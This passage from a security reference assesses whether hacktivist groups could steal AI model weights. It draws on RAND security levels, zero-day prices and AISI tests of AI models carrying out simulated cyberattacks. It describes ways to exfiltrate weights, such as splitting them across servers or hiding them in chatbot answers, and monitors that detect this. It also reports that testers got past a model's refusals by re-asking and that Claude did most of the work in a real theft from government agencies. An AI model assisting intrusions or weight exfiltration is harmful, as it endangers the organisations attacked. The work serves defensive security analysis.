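Some successful intrusions are probably missing too. Fisher robbed the bank on the Isle of Man in 2016 but didn't leak its emails until November 2019. The Cyber Partisans told The Record in 2025 that most of their operations were now classified. Victims can also withhold information. Mexico's defence ministry gave no details of its breach, and Mexican companies didn't have to report theirs, according to *Weak regulation leaves Mexico vulnerable to cybercrime* (2022).

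The strongest hacktivist operation may therefore have been more capable than the attack on Aeroflot. It could have involved a full ten professionals, or used a zero-day that the victim never discovered, and either would place it more firmly in OC3. A hidden OC4 operation by an independent group is much less likely, because that tier requires a state's resources.

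## Zero-day access and the effect of AI tools

The use of a zero-day would strengthen the case for rating an attack like the one on Aeroflot as OC3. How much depends on whether the group found the zero-day itself, bought it or received it from a sponsor. AI tools make the rating harder to judge because they can now do some of the work that used to require a skilled intruder.

### Four kinds of access

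Nevo and colleagues separate known flaws, individual zero-days and "direct access to zero-days at scale" in their list of ways to steal model weights. They treat finding and buying a single zero-day as one method, because the difference may not matter much to a defender. The difference matters when rating attackers, because a group without the skill to find a zero-day may still have the money to buy one.

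| Kind of access | What the group needs | What it suggests about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Using a known flaw | A working exploit and a victim without the patch | Very little, as every tier does this |
| Finding one zero-day | Someone who can research a product in depth | High skill in at least one person |
| Buying one zero-day | Money and a willing seller | Funds or a sponsor, but not skill |
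| Holding a steady supply | Legal powers, a permanent research team or repeated purchases | Resources that usually belong to a state |

Comparing the date of an attack with the date of the patch is often enough to show that a flaw was already known. Guacamaya exploited Microsoft Exchange flaws months after Microsoft had released the patches, so those break-ins are not evidence of zero-day access.

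Attacks that come before the patch are harder to classify, partly because "zero-day" has two meanings. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), the yearly review from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Nevo and colleagues use the term only for flaws that the vendor and the wider security community haven't identified. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday, hacktivists exploit it on Wednesday and the vendor releases a patch on Friday. Google would count this as a zero-day, even though the hacktivists only had to act quickly on a flaw someone else had found.

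It also helps to check who else had the flaw. In July 2025, UNC2165, a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp, spread malware through a zero-day that other attackers were exploiting in the same period. Groups that exploit the same zero-day at the same time may well have got it from a common supplier, so its use alone doesn't show that any of them found it.

GTIG saw the extortion group FIN11, or attackers associated with it, exploit zero-days in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This shows that a private group can keep obtaining zero-days, but a few over five years is far fewer than the 50 that Nevo and colleagues use to illustrate access at scale. Their example of how a state can reach that scale is China, where the law requires people who find a zero-day to tell the government before telling the product's maker.

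A hacktivist group can't pass such a law, but it might steal source code to look for new flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe Chinese spies who broke into technology companies and took intellectual property, potentially including source code, which could help them find new flaws in those companies' products. Phineas Fisher stole source code from Gamma Group, but she published it. A group that kept the code to itself would still need people able to search it for flaws.

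### Who exploited zero-days in 2025

GTIG tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. It could attribute 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026).

| Type of attacker | Zero-days |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors | 18 |
| State-sponsored espionage groups | 15 |
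| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Hacktivists | 0 (the other three types add up to 42) |
| Not attributed | 48 |

The table combines firm and likely attributions. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports 15 firm attributions to surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, and 12 to states. Surveillance vendors exceeded state espionage groups for the first time. But GTIG's Clement Lecigne said most of the vendors it tracks "primarily sell to nation-states", so governments were probably the end users in most of the 33 cases in the first two rows.

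Charrier and colleagues don't mention hacktivists, which fits the count of zero. But the count doesn't prove that hacktivists used no zero-days, because Google left more than half of the flaws unattributed. If hacktivists had been behind 5% of all exploited zero-days, a random sample of 42 would still contain none of theirs about 12% of the time. A 10% share would be much harder to reconcile with the count, since the chance of seeing none falls to about 1%.

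The attributed flaws aren't a random sample. Hacktivists claim their attacks publicly, which should make them easier to identify than spies, but they often keep quiet or mislead people about how they got in. Google also counts only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues think they are missing some in edge devices (the routers, firewalls and VPN appliances between a company's network and the internet), because most of these can't run the usual monitoring software. The zero-day Fisher used against Hacking Team was in an edge device.

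The figures support a modest conclusion: zero-day use by hacktivists is rare enough that an assessor should want specific evidence before assuming it.

### What a zero-day costs

Brokers buy zero-days from the people who find them and resell them. Nevo and colleagues found prices from $10,000 to $2.5 million in 2024. They also mention $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code in Chrome, but only to illustrate how people estimate the cost of an attack.

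More recent list prices are higher. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiled public lists in early 2026, reports that the broker Crowdfense offers $2 million to $3 million for a full Chrome chain. A chain combines flaws, in this case to run code in the browser, escape the restrictions around it and take control of the computer. The $500,000 figure is lower largely because it covers only the first of those steps. Crowdfense's payouts start at $10,000, according to Security Affairs.

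Peter Williams, who ran the hacking-tools business Trenchant, stole eight tools from his employer and signed contracts worth $4 million to sell them to the Russian broker Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. That averages $500,000 per tool, which gives an idea of what sellers get. Individual prices may have varied widely, because some of what he took may have been components rather than complete exploits, according to CyberScoop.

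| Item | Price | Compared with the OC2 maximum of $10,000 | Compared with the OC3 maximum of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest Crowdfense payout | $10,000 | All of it | 1% |
| RAND's illustrative Chrome flaw | $500,000 | 50 times | Half |
| Average tool in the Williams case | $500,000 | 50 times | Half |
| Crowdfense, full Chrome chain | $2 million to $3 million | 200 to 300 times | 2 to 3 times |
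| Crowdfense, iPhone chain needing no click | $5 million to $7 million | 500 to 700 times | 5 to 7 times |

An OC2 group can't afford a browser exploit, and even an OC3 group couldn't afford a full Chrome exploit chain. Crowdfense offered $3 million for iPhone flaws in 2019, and prices have risen since then, which 9to5Mac attributes to better security and faster patching by companies such as Apple and Google. RAND's budget limits have stayed the same, so an OC3 operation can now afford less of what is on the market.

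But a group can enter a company's network without an iPhone exploit chain. State espionage groups used just over half of their attributed zero-days in 2025 against edge devices and security appliances, and TrendAI finds that brokers pay much less for flaws in edge devices than for other exploits. An OC3 budget might well cover an edge-device flaw. With an OC2 budget, a group could buy only one of the cheapest exploits on the market and would have nothing left for the rest of the operation.

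These are also the prices that brokers pay, and their customers would presumably pay more. A buyer would have to find a willing seller too. Crowdfense sells to institutional clients, and Operation Zero is known for selling to the Russian government and other non-NATO countries. SecurityWeek says such firms usually sell to government agencies or private organisations. A hacktivist group with $500,000 might therefore find no seller, while a state-backed persona could get the same flaw free from its sponsor.

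A group that finds a flaw itself avoids both problems. It mostly needs the researcher's time, which a volunteer may give for free. Nevo and colleagues add that attackers can generally keep a zero-day secret for longer if they found it themselves. They cite an earlier RAND study in which outsiders took a median of five years to detect a flaw after an exploit developer discovered it. Hacktivists are more likely to get zero-days from one talented member than from a large donation.

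### What one zero-day proves about the tier

One zero-day doesn't put an operation in OC3, because OC3 also requires about ten professionals, several months and major infrastructure. A single person can find a zero-day, and many of those in business equipment come from basic mistakes. Charrier and colleagues describe common weaknesses in such equipment as "rudimentary avenues for initial access".

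A zero-day may also be only a small part of the attack. In late 2025 GTIG obtained an exploit that combined two known flaws in a SonicWall remote-access appliance with one zero-day. The known flaws let the attacker log in as an administrator and run commands, and the zero-day then gave full control of the device. An attacker on the internet couldn't have used the zero-day alone, because the vulnerable program accepted connections only from inside the appliance. The patches for the known flaws would therefore have stopped this attack, even if the appliance's owner didn't know about the zero-day.

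Even a zero-day that works from outside usually gets an attacker past only one barrier. Nevo and colleagues argue that monitoring software and a modest number of defensive layers can stop an attacker with two zero-days, but that an attacker with 50 can get around them. The number of zero-days a group had is therefore more informative than whether it had one. The experts they consulted considered finding an individual zero-day far more feasible at OC3 than at OC2, so a zero-day that a group discovered itself is useful evidence of skill, but an assessor still has to look at the group's people, time and money.

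A lack of zero-days doesn't show that a group is below OC3 either. Before 2025 GTIG had never seen UNC2165 use a zero-day to get into a victim's network, although Evil Corp is the sort of well-known criminal group that RAND gives as an example of OC3. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean state groups in 2024 and none in 2025, but that isn't a good reason to conclude that North Korea dropped several tiers in a year.

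Attackers also have a financial reason not to use a zero-day when a simpler method will work, as one did at Aeroflot. Using a zero-day risks revealing it. The vendor can then patch it, and the attacker loses something worth perhaps half a million dollars.

### What AI models can do in simulated attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and across all 10 it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

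AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, based on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April version had failed that range every time.

This is a large advance in skill, but the task is small by RAND's standards. At 160 hours a month, the OC3 benchmark of 60 person-months comes to 9,600 hours, or 480 times the 20 hours an expert would need to finish the range. A model that can finish it would greatly help a hacktivist group that has no expert, but would help less if the group already had one.

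#### Models that anyone can download

Hacktivists may not be able to use the best closed models, at least not openly, because their developers can monitor and ban customers. Open-weight models are easier to misuse because, like stolen weights, they run outside the developer's control.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

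If that lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. AISI warned against extrapolating this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps that open-weight developers might not repeat so quickly. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart supports the caution. According to The Decoder, the Chinese model Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

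Cost is unlikely to be a barrier. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6. The OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2, and even an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would pay for about 20.

#### AI and the search for zero-days

AI may also make zero-days easier to obtain. Google has identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop, the first such case it has seen. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first.

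If such cases become common, a zero-day will be weaker evidence that a group has a skilled human researcher, and assessors will need to ask how the group found the flaw. One person with a good model might also find flaws repeatedly, which would make the distinction between having one zero-day and having a steady supply less clear.

### Which parts of the tier definitions AI affects

RAND defines its tiers by several inputs, and AI doesn't affect them equally.

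| Input | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Skill | Large, especially for groups without an expert |
| Time | Large for research, coding and routine steps |
| People | Moderate to large for work at a keyboard |
| Money | Lower wages, with small new costs for running models |
| Infrastructure | Small, as the group still needs servers and storage |
| Prior access | None |
| State resources | None |
| Physical reach | None |

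AISI reports that the best models could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience in 2023, and began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience in 2025. How much this helps attackers depends on what they already know. Zhang points out that an expert needs only marginal help from AI for a complex operation, while someone without expertise may depend on it for tasks that an expert would find routine. An expert like Fisher would mainly get more done. The volunteers who run NoName057(16)'s attack software would gain skills they lack, but might not notice the model's mistakes.

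To match the staffing in the OC3 benchmark, one person working for six weeks would need AI to multiply their output by 43, while four hacktivists working for two months would need a factor of only 7.5. AISI's tests don't measure this factor, and it would vary between tasks, since a model may write a script in minutes but can't make a victim open an email sooner. A factor of 7.5 still seems much more plausible than 43, so AI is most likely to move a group into OC3 if the group is already between OC3 and the tier below.

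Claude did most of the remote work in the theft from nine Mexican government agencies. The thieves may not have been hacktivists, but the theft shows what a small hacktivist group could do with AI.

AI can help attackers get in, for instance by writing convincing phishing emails, which Nevo and colleagues expected to be among the first uses. But it can't give an outsider prior access, such as an employee's legitimate permissions or a foothold that someone established years ago. AISI's ranges don't test the entry stage, because the model starts with access to the network.

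AI could plausibly give an OC2 group the output of an OC3 group, but it can't turn an OC3 group into an intelligence agency, because software can't replace the abilities that distinguish OC4 from OC3. A model can't protect hackers from arrest, order a telephone company to intercept messages or walk into a data centre. It might help a group persuade someone to enter a data centre, but the assessor should then count that person as a recruit.

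### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

To prevent this kind of misuse, AI developers can train models to refuse, monitor what customers do and keep the most dangerous models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. These measures probably deter casual users, but they didn't stop the Mexican group, which relied on closed commercial models. They also offer little protection once a capable model is open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and attacks without pushback.

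Defenders can use the same tools. Charrier and colleagues expect AI agents to find unknown flaws and help vendors patch them before anyone exploits them. AISI sees the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. If a vendor used AI to remove most of the easy flaws from its product, hacktivists would have fewer to find.

This argument applies to some victims more than others. Hacktivists have mostly relied on flaws that already had patches, and finding more flaws doesn't help an organisation that fails to install the fixes. It may even hurt, because attackers can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and GTIG finds that widespread exploitation is following disclosure more quickly. Faster discovery should benefit an AI developer that patches promptly, but a ministry that leaves its mail server unpatched for a year will be worse off.

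The simulations are also easier than real attacks on well-defended networks. AISI built its ranges with vulnerabilities in them, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Decoder reports that AISI is now building tests with active defences.

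The missing alarms matter especially when interpreting "3 of 10". If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, and the extra runs cost very little. In a real network the attempts wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders, who could close the way in before a second attempt.

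## What guarded weights demand of an attacker

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. A developer that takes theft seriously has people watching for intruders and can also set up its systems so that someone who gets in still can't copy the weights. RAND describes how to do this at five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
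|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access lists, encryption, standard security products |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, staff on call day and night |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
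| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those institutions (OC5) | Complete isolation or purpose-built hardware, eight independent layers |

RAND gives each security level a benchmark, which lists roughly the minimum measures for that level and includes everything required at the levels below. RAND's claims are more cautious at higher levels. A system at SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND thought nobody could yet achieve SL5, and the first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026. Hacktivists without government backing are far below OC5, so the relevant levels here are SL2, SL3 and SL4.

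The easiest route to any copy of the weights determines a developer's real security level. If a researcher leaves a copy on an ordinary server, a thief can take that copy, however well the developer guards the others.

### SL2 closes the usual ways in

Most of the SL2 benchmark is ordinary good practice applied everywhere, but meeting it would have stopped or hindered most of the hacktivist intrusions described earlier.

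Guacamaya got into Latin American mail servers through flaws that Microsoft had patched months before. At SL2, the developer installs security updates on its production systems within 21 days and on personal devices within seven, and it blocks access from any machine without current updates. A group that depends on old flaws would have to attack before the developer installed the patches, or find a machine that the developer had forgotten.

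Stolen passwords are also less useful at SL2, because anyone who wants to reach the weights needs a hardware security key, a small device that proves its owner is present. The developer requires the key for every sensitive interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. Phineas Fisher got into Hacking Team's systems partly by watching administrators type and intercepting their two-factor logins. If they had used hardware keys, she would have had to take over a machine while its user was logged in and act within about a minute.

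SL2 also requires an outside firm to test the defences, and a qualified team on call at all hours. Aeroflot's contractor reportedly did nothing more after removing the intruders in January 2025, which gave them the chance to return in May.

But SL2 still leaves the weights fairly easy to reach from inside. The whole development team may have access, and researchers may make extra copies on internal servers as long as those copies meet the same requirements. An intruder who took over one researcher's machine might be able to reach a copy. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

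### SL3 assumes that someone is already inside

At SL3, defenders have to assume that an attacker has unexpected access and consider what that person could do next. The attacker might have this access as an employee, through a zero-day, or from studying the system for longer than its developers have.

#### Central storage and restricted interfaces

The developer keeps the weights in a few managed locations, on dedicated machines. This is possible because weights are a set of files, whereas Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as spread across code, documents and people's heads.

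Even authorised staff can't read the files directly. They work through interfaces that make copying difficult, and RAND suggests three kinds:

- reviewed functions that let people use or fine-tune the model without returning the weights
- a secure environment where researchers can run any code they like but can take out very little data
- an isolated room with no network connection, which storage devices may not enter or leave

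The reviewed functions need a lot of care, because someone could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that returns just one per request.

RAND also limits how many people get each kind of access. At most 100 people may run their own code under an output limit, at most 50 may use the isolated room, and at most 20 may copy the weights. A hacktivist group that steals a random employee's account would probably get no access to the weights, and an account belonging to one of the 100 would let it extract only as much data as the output limit allows.

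These restrictions make research harder. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work don't meet the benchmark, because they require full access to the weights. A developer at SL3 has to replace such tools, move them into the isolated room or grant exceptions, and each exception gives a thief another possible route to the weights.

#### Approval by several people

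Making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Changes to sensitive code require approval from at least two people, so an intruder with one developer's account can't quietly rewrite the interface to release the weights.

Two stolen accounts might be enough to propose a change and approve it, so SL3 also calls for a security review before any sensitive action. SL4 adds a waiting period, such as 24 hours, so that intruders can't push a change through overnight while the accounts' owners are asleep.

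#### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, looks valuable, but no employee has any reason to touch it. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server. Anyone who opens the files sets off an alarm.

Decoy copies of the weights, or honeypots, should in principle work well against hacktivists, because an outsider has to search an unfamiliar network and may not know which copy is real. But many of RAND's experts considered honeypots ineffective. An attacker who knows about them might distrust any copy that is easy to reach, though that distrust would at least slow the search.

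#### Two independent layers

RAND counts two layers of defence as independent only if each should hold even after the other has failed completely. If a group has a 10% chance of getting past each independent layer, it has a 1% chance of getting past two and a 0.01% chance of getting past SL4's four.

Real layers are rarely that independent. If the same administrator can switch off both, an attacker who compromises that administrator defeats both, and the chance goes back up to 10%. RAND recommends testing each layer separately and treating the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. The testers should be an elite outside team that knows the system's design and has an employee's credentials.

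At SL3, Fisher's zero-day would have got her past only one of the two layers, and she would have needed another way past the second while a security team looked for her. That team has at least two dozen people or 5% of the developer's staff, whichever is larger, and at least one of them has dealt with state-level intruders. It would probably outnumber the attackers in any of the hacktivist intrusions described earlier.

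### SL4 puts the limits into hardware

An intruder who controls a computer can change its software, including any software that limits how much data leaves it. At SL4, the developer therefore moves the most important limits into hardware.

The weights sit in a physically separate, protected setup, which can be a single machine or a whole data centre. All communication with the outside goes through simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and handles only requests to use the model or, if necessary, to train it. Total output per year must stay below a fixed share of the weights' size, and RAND suggests 5%. The developer enforces this with, for instance, cables of limited bandwidth, which a hacker couldn't make faster even after taking over every computer in the setup.

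Phones and laptops are forbidden near the setup. The security team grows to about 100 people, including specialists who can find zero-days and at least ten people with experience of state-level intruders.

Experts disagreed about SL3 only on details, such as whether to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The benchmarks are therefore more reliable for judging hacktivists than for judging intelligence services.

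SL4 is also expensive and awkward to implement. RAND suspected that cloud providers' standard services couldn't meet SL4's storage requirements, so a developer that rents its computers might need a special arrangement.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The size of the weights helps the defender only if something slows the copying. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

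Guacamaya took three times as much data from Mexico's defence ministry alone, so size by itself wouldn't stop a hacktivist group. At 1 gigabit per second, intruders could finish the copying overnight. At 10 megabits per second, it would take longer than the 14 days that a typical intruder goes undetected, according to the Mandiant figures that Zhang cites.

A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. Models still work fairly well when each weight is stored in four bits instead of 16, which cuts the size to a quarter. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", divided into parts that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how much difference this makes, and its last column applies the SL4 limit of 5% a year, which is 100 gigabytes for this model.

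| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | Under the SL4 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 20 years |
| A four-bit version | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 15 months |

Under a limit that appears to give 20 years of protection, an attacker could take the smallest copy in the table in only 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory. For this model, that means a limit of 10 gigabytes a year, and even the smallest copy would take more than 12 years to steal.

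#### One slow account or many

SL3 limits the output of some interfaces but not all. RAND's example is a server that returns 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying 2 terabytes would take about 570 years. (RAND describes the rate as about 100 bits per second, but 400 kilobytes an hour is about 900.)

RAND also suggests that approved researchers could take out 1 gigabyte a month each, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder would need almost 42 years to take the four-bit version through one account, or ten months through all 50. The number of accounts therefore matters as much as the limit on each. To finish within a year, an attacker would have to compromise nearly all of them and stay unnoticed for most of that time.

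The same problem is worse with servers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls 10,000 of them and takes a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. For the 2-terabyte model, each server would send 200 megabytes, which takes less than three minutes at 10 megabits per second. A developer therefore has to limit the total amount of data sent by all servers, not just the rate at each one.

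#### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

At least one developer, Anthropic, has put this idea into practice by limiting the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Unusual traffic can trigger an alarm, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic also found that setting the limits required learning which data was leaving its systems and why, which made intruders easier to spot.

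Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected to eventually reach limits low enough that even an attacker who had already compromised its systems in other ways would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. It evidently hadn't reached those limits in May 2025. Anthropic hasn't published the rates, so outsiders can't tell whether its controls were closer to the 4.4 hours or the 18.5 days.

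#### Hiding weights in a chatbot's answers

A strict limit on output conflicts with running a popular chatbot. According to Rinberg and colleagues, traffic in and out of such services is often hundreds of gigabytes a day, while the SL4 limit for the example model is 100 gigabytes a year. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and seriously harm legitimate use.

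If the developer lets the chatbot's answers through, an attacker who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in them. The answers would look normal to a casual reader, and an accomplice posing as a customer would collect and decode them.

The defence that Rinberg and colleagues propose checks a language model's answers by rerunning some of them. The model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so a second run with the same model, question and seed should give almost exactly the same answer. The developer logs all three, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample of the answers. Rounding differences between chips occasionally change a token even when nobody has interfered, so the server estimates how likely each token was in an honest run and flags the ones that are too unlikely. An attacker who wants to avoid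 detection can hide data only within the small variations that occur in honest runs.

The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one of the largest, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic for hidden data, with false alarms in at most 1% of cases. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one. At the same rate, stealing the 500-gigabyte version of the example model would take more than 100 days instead of half a day.

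These results depend on the strong assumptions that the attacker can't touch the checking server or the logs, can't predict which answers will be checked, and has no other way to send data out. The tested models are also far smaller than frontier ones. More importantly for hacktivists, an attacker would have to complete the whole intrusion to control the server that runs the model, then keep that control for months without being noticed.

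### What developers promise

Anthropic's bandwidth limits are part of its ASL-3 security standard, one of the AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard calls for the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic adopted the standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed it.

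Hacktivists come first in the list of attackers that Anthropic's security standard covers. The list also includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks around zero-days.

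This division fits the hacktivist groups in this reference fairly well. The Cyber Partisans or Guacamaya would be in scope. A self-described hacktivist persona such as Handala would be out of scope if a ministry used it to single out Anthropic.

Anthropic justified the exclusions by saying that the model shouldn't add much to what such powerful actors can already do. That argument is reasonable if they only use the model themselves, but weaker if they publish the stolen weights, because that would also give the weights to people the standard is supposed to keep out.

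Anthropic's protections include more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software, and Anthropic uses decoys. Security or related roles made up 5.2% of its staff, just above RAND's 5% figure for SL3.

ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. SL3 covers insiders with significant access to sensitive resources, whom ASL-3 did not cover in 2025.

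Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale more directly. Its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommended security aligned with SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL3 for others. The difference matters for hacktivists because SL2 is meant to stop OC2 operations, and the Aeroflot attack probably reached the lower part of OC3. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework required stronger security for more capable models but didn't use RAND's levels, which makes it harder to compare.

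#### The dispute over insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, whether or not a state had recruited them (version 2.2; Anthropic, 2026). The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. An ordinary researcher or an engineer who has never broken into anything could qualify.

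Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected publicly that Anthropic had weakened the requirements a week before announcing that it met them. Anthropic's policy page calls the change a "minor revision". The company has also said it will keep improving its protections against such insiders as it prepares for higher security levels.

Greenblatt's criticism seems right about the scope. The people the revision excluded are the ones who could most easily take the weights, and RAND treats them as a central concern at SL3. But Anthropic requires a second person to approve their access too, so the exclusion didn't leave them unsupervised.

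The standard covers a hacktivist group that steals an authorised researcher's password. If the group instead persuades the researcher to help, the standard covers the group but not the researcher, so a developer could keep its promise and still be vulnerable to the two working together.

The dispute also concerns only what Anthropic promised. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it met even the narrower standard, because the company lists its controls but does not publish test results for them. It did disclose that it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to those controls.

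#### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the main argument for the rewrite was a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all frontier developers, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind less responsible ones if it slowed down alone.

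Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is built around safety roadmaps and published risk reports, and it covers the old safety levels in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs". The list that names hacktivists is therefore best cited as a May 2025 commitment by Anthropic, since later versions may not repeat it.

### How well developers guard their weights in practice

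The best-known leaks of model weights involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 17 minutes.

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to belong to the French company Mistral. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The copy was compressed, but people still found it useful, which supports RAND's advice to plan for the theft of four-bit copies.

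These are presumably the one or two leaks that RAND counted. They don't show how hard it is to break into a developer's network, since both companies had already given copies to outsiders. A hacktivist with a research post or a job at a customer that had the weights could have leaked them too. Following the SL3 benchmark would have prevented both leaks, because it bars outside services from accessing the weights and requires separate approval for each full copy.

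There is little public evidence on how developers store their unreleased weights. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully put in place. These included gathering all copies of the weights into a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces. Those measures are the core of SL3, and most should have been feasible within about a year. Anthropic's 2025 account suggests that it has since made progress on several of them, but this is self-reported.

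The two 2026 break-ins described at the start of this reference are more independent evidence, though limited. Neither the Discord group that used Claude Mythos nor the researchers who reached OpenAI accounts appear to have needed more than OC2 resources. They got in through a contractor and a supplier's software. Even SL2 requires the developer to check that its partners' security is adequate.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which is an SL2 measure, led the researchers to find a hole in its other defences. But neither break-in tested how much further a hostile group could have gone. To find out, someone would have to start from a compromised employee account and try to reach the weights, as RAND's SL3 testers do, and then publish the result.

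## Working out the gap with RAND's scores

Without a published test of that kind, the best available numbers are expert estimates. Nevo and colleagues listed 38 methods an attacker might use to get at model weights and scored how likely each tier of attacker is to succeed with each one. The scores show what an OC3 group can do that an OC2 group mostly can't, and give a rough idea of the odds of a theft.

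### Where the scores come from

RAND developed the scores for its 2024 report with the experts it interviewed. The experts first gave their own estimates, then commented on draft scores and discussed them at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND disregarded an opinion if the evidence directly contradicted it, for example if an expert called a method infeasible for attackers in a tier who had already used it.

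Each score stands for a 20-point range of probability. The last two columns below count how many of the 38 methods get each score.

| Score | Chance of success | Methods at OC2 | Methods at OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | 23 | 9 |
| 2 | 20–40% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 40–60% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 60–80% | 2 | 11 |
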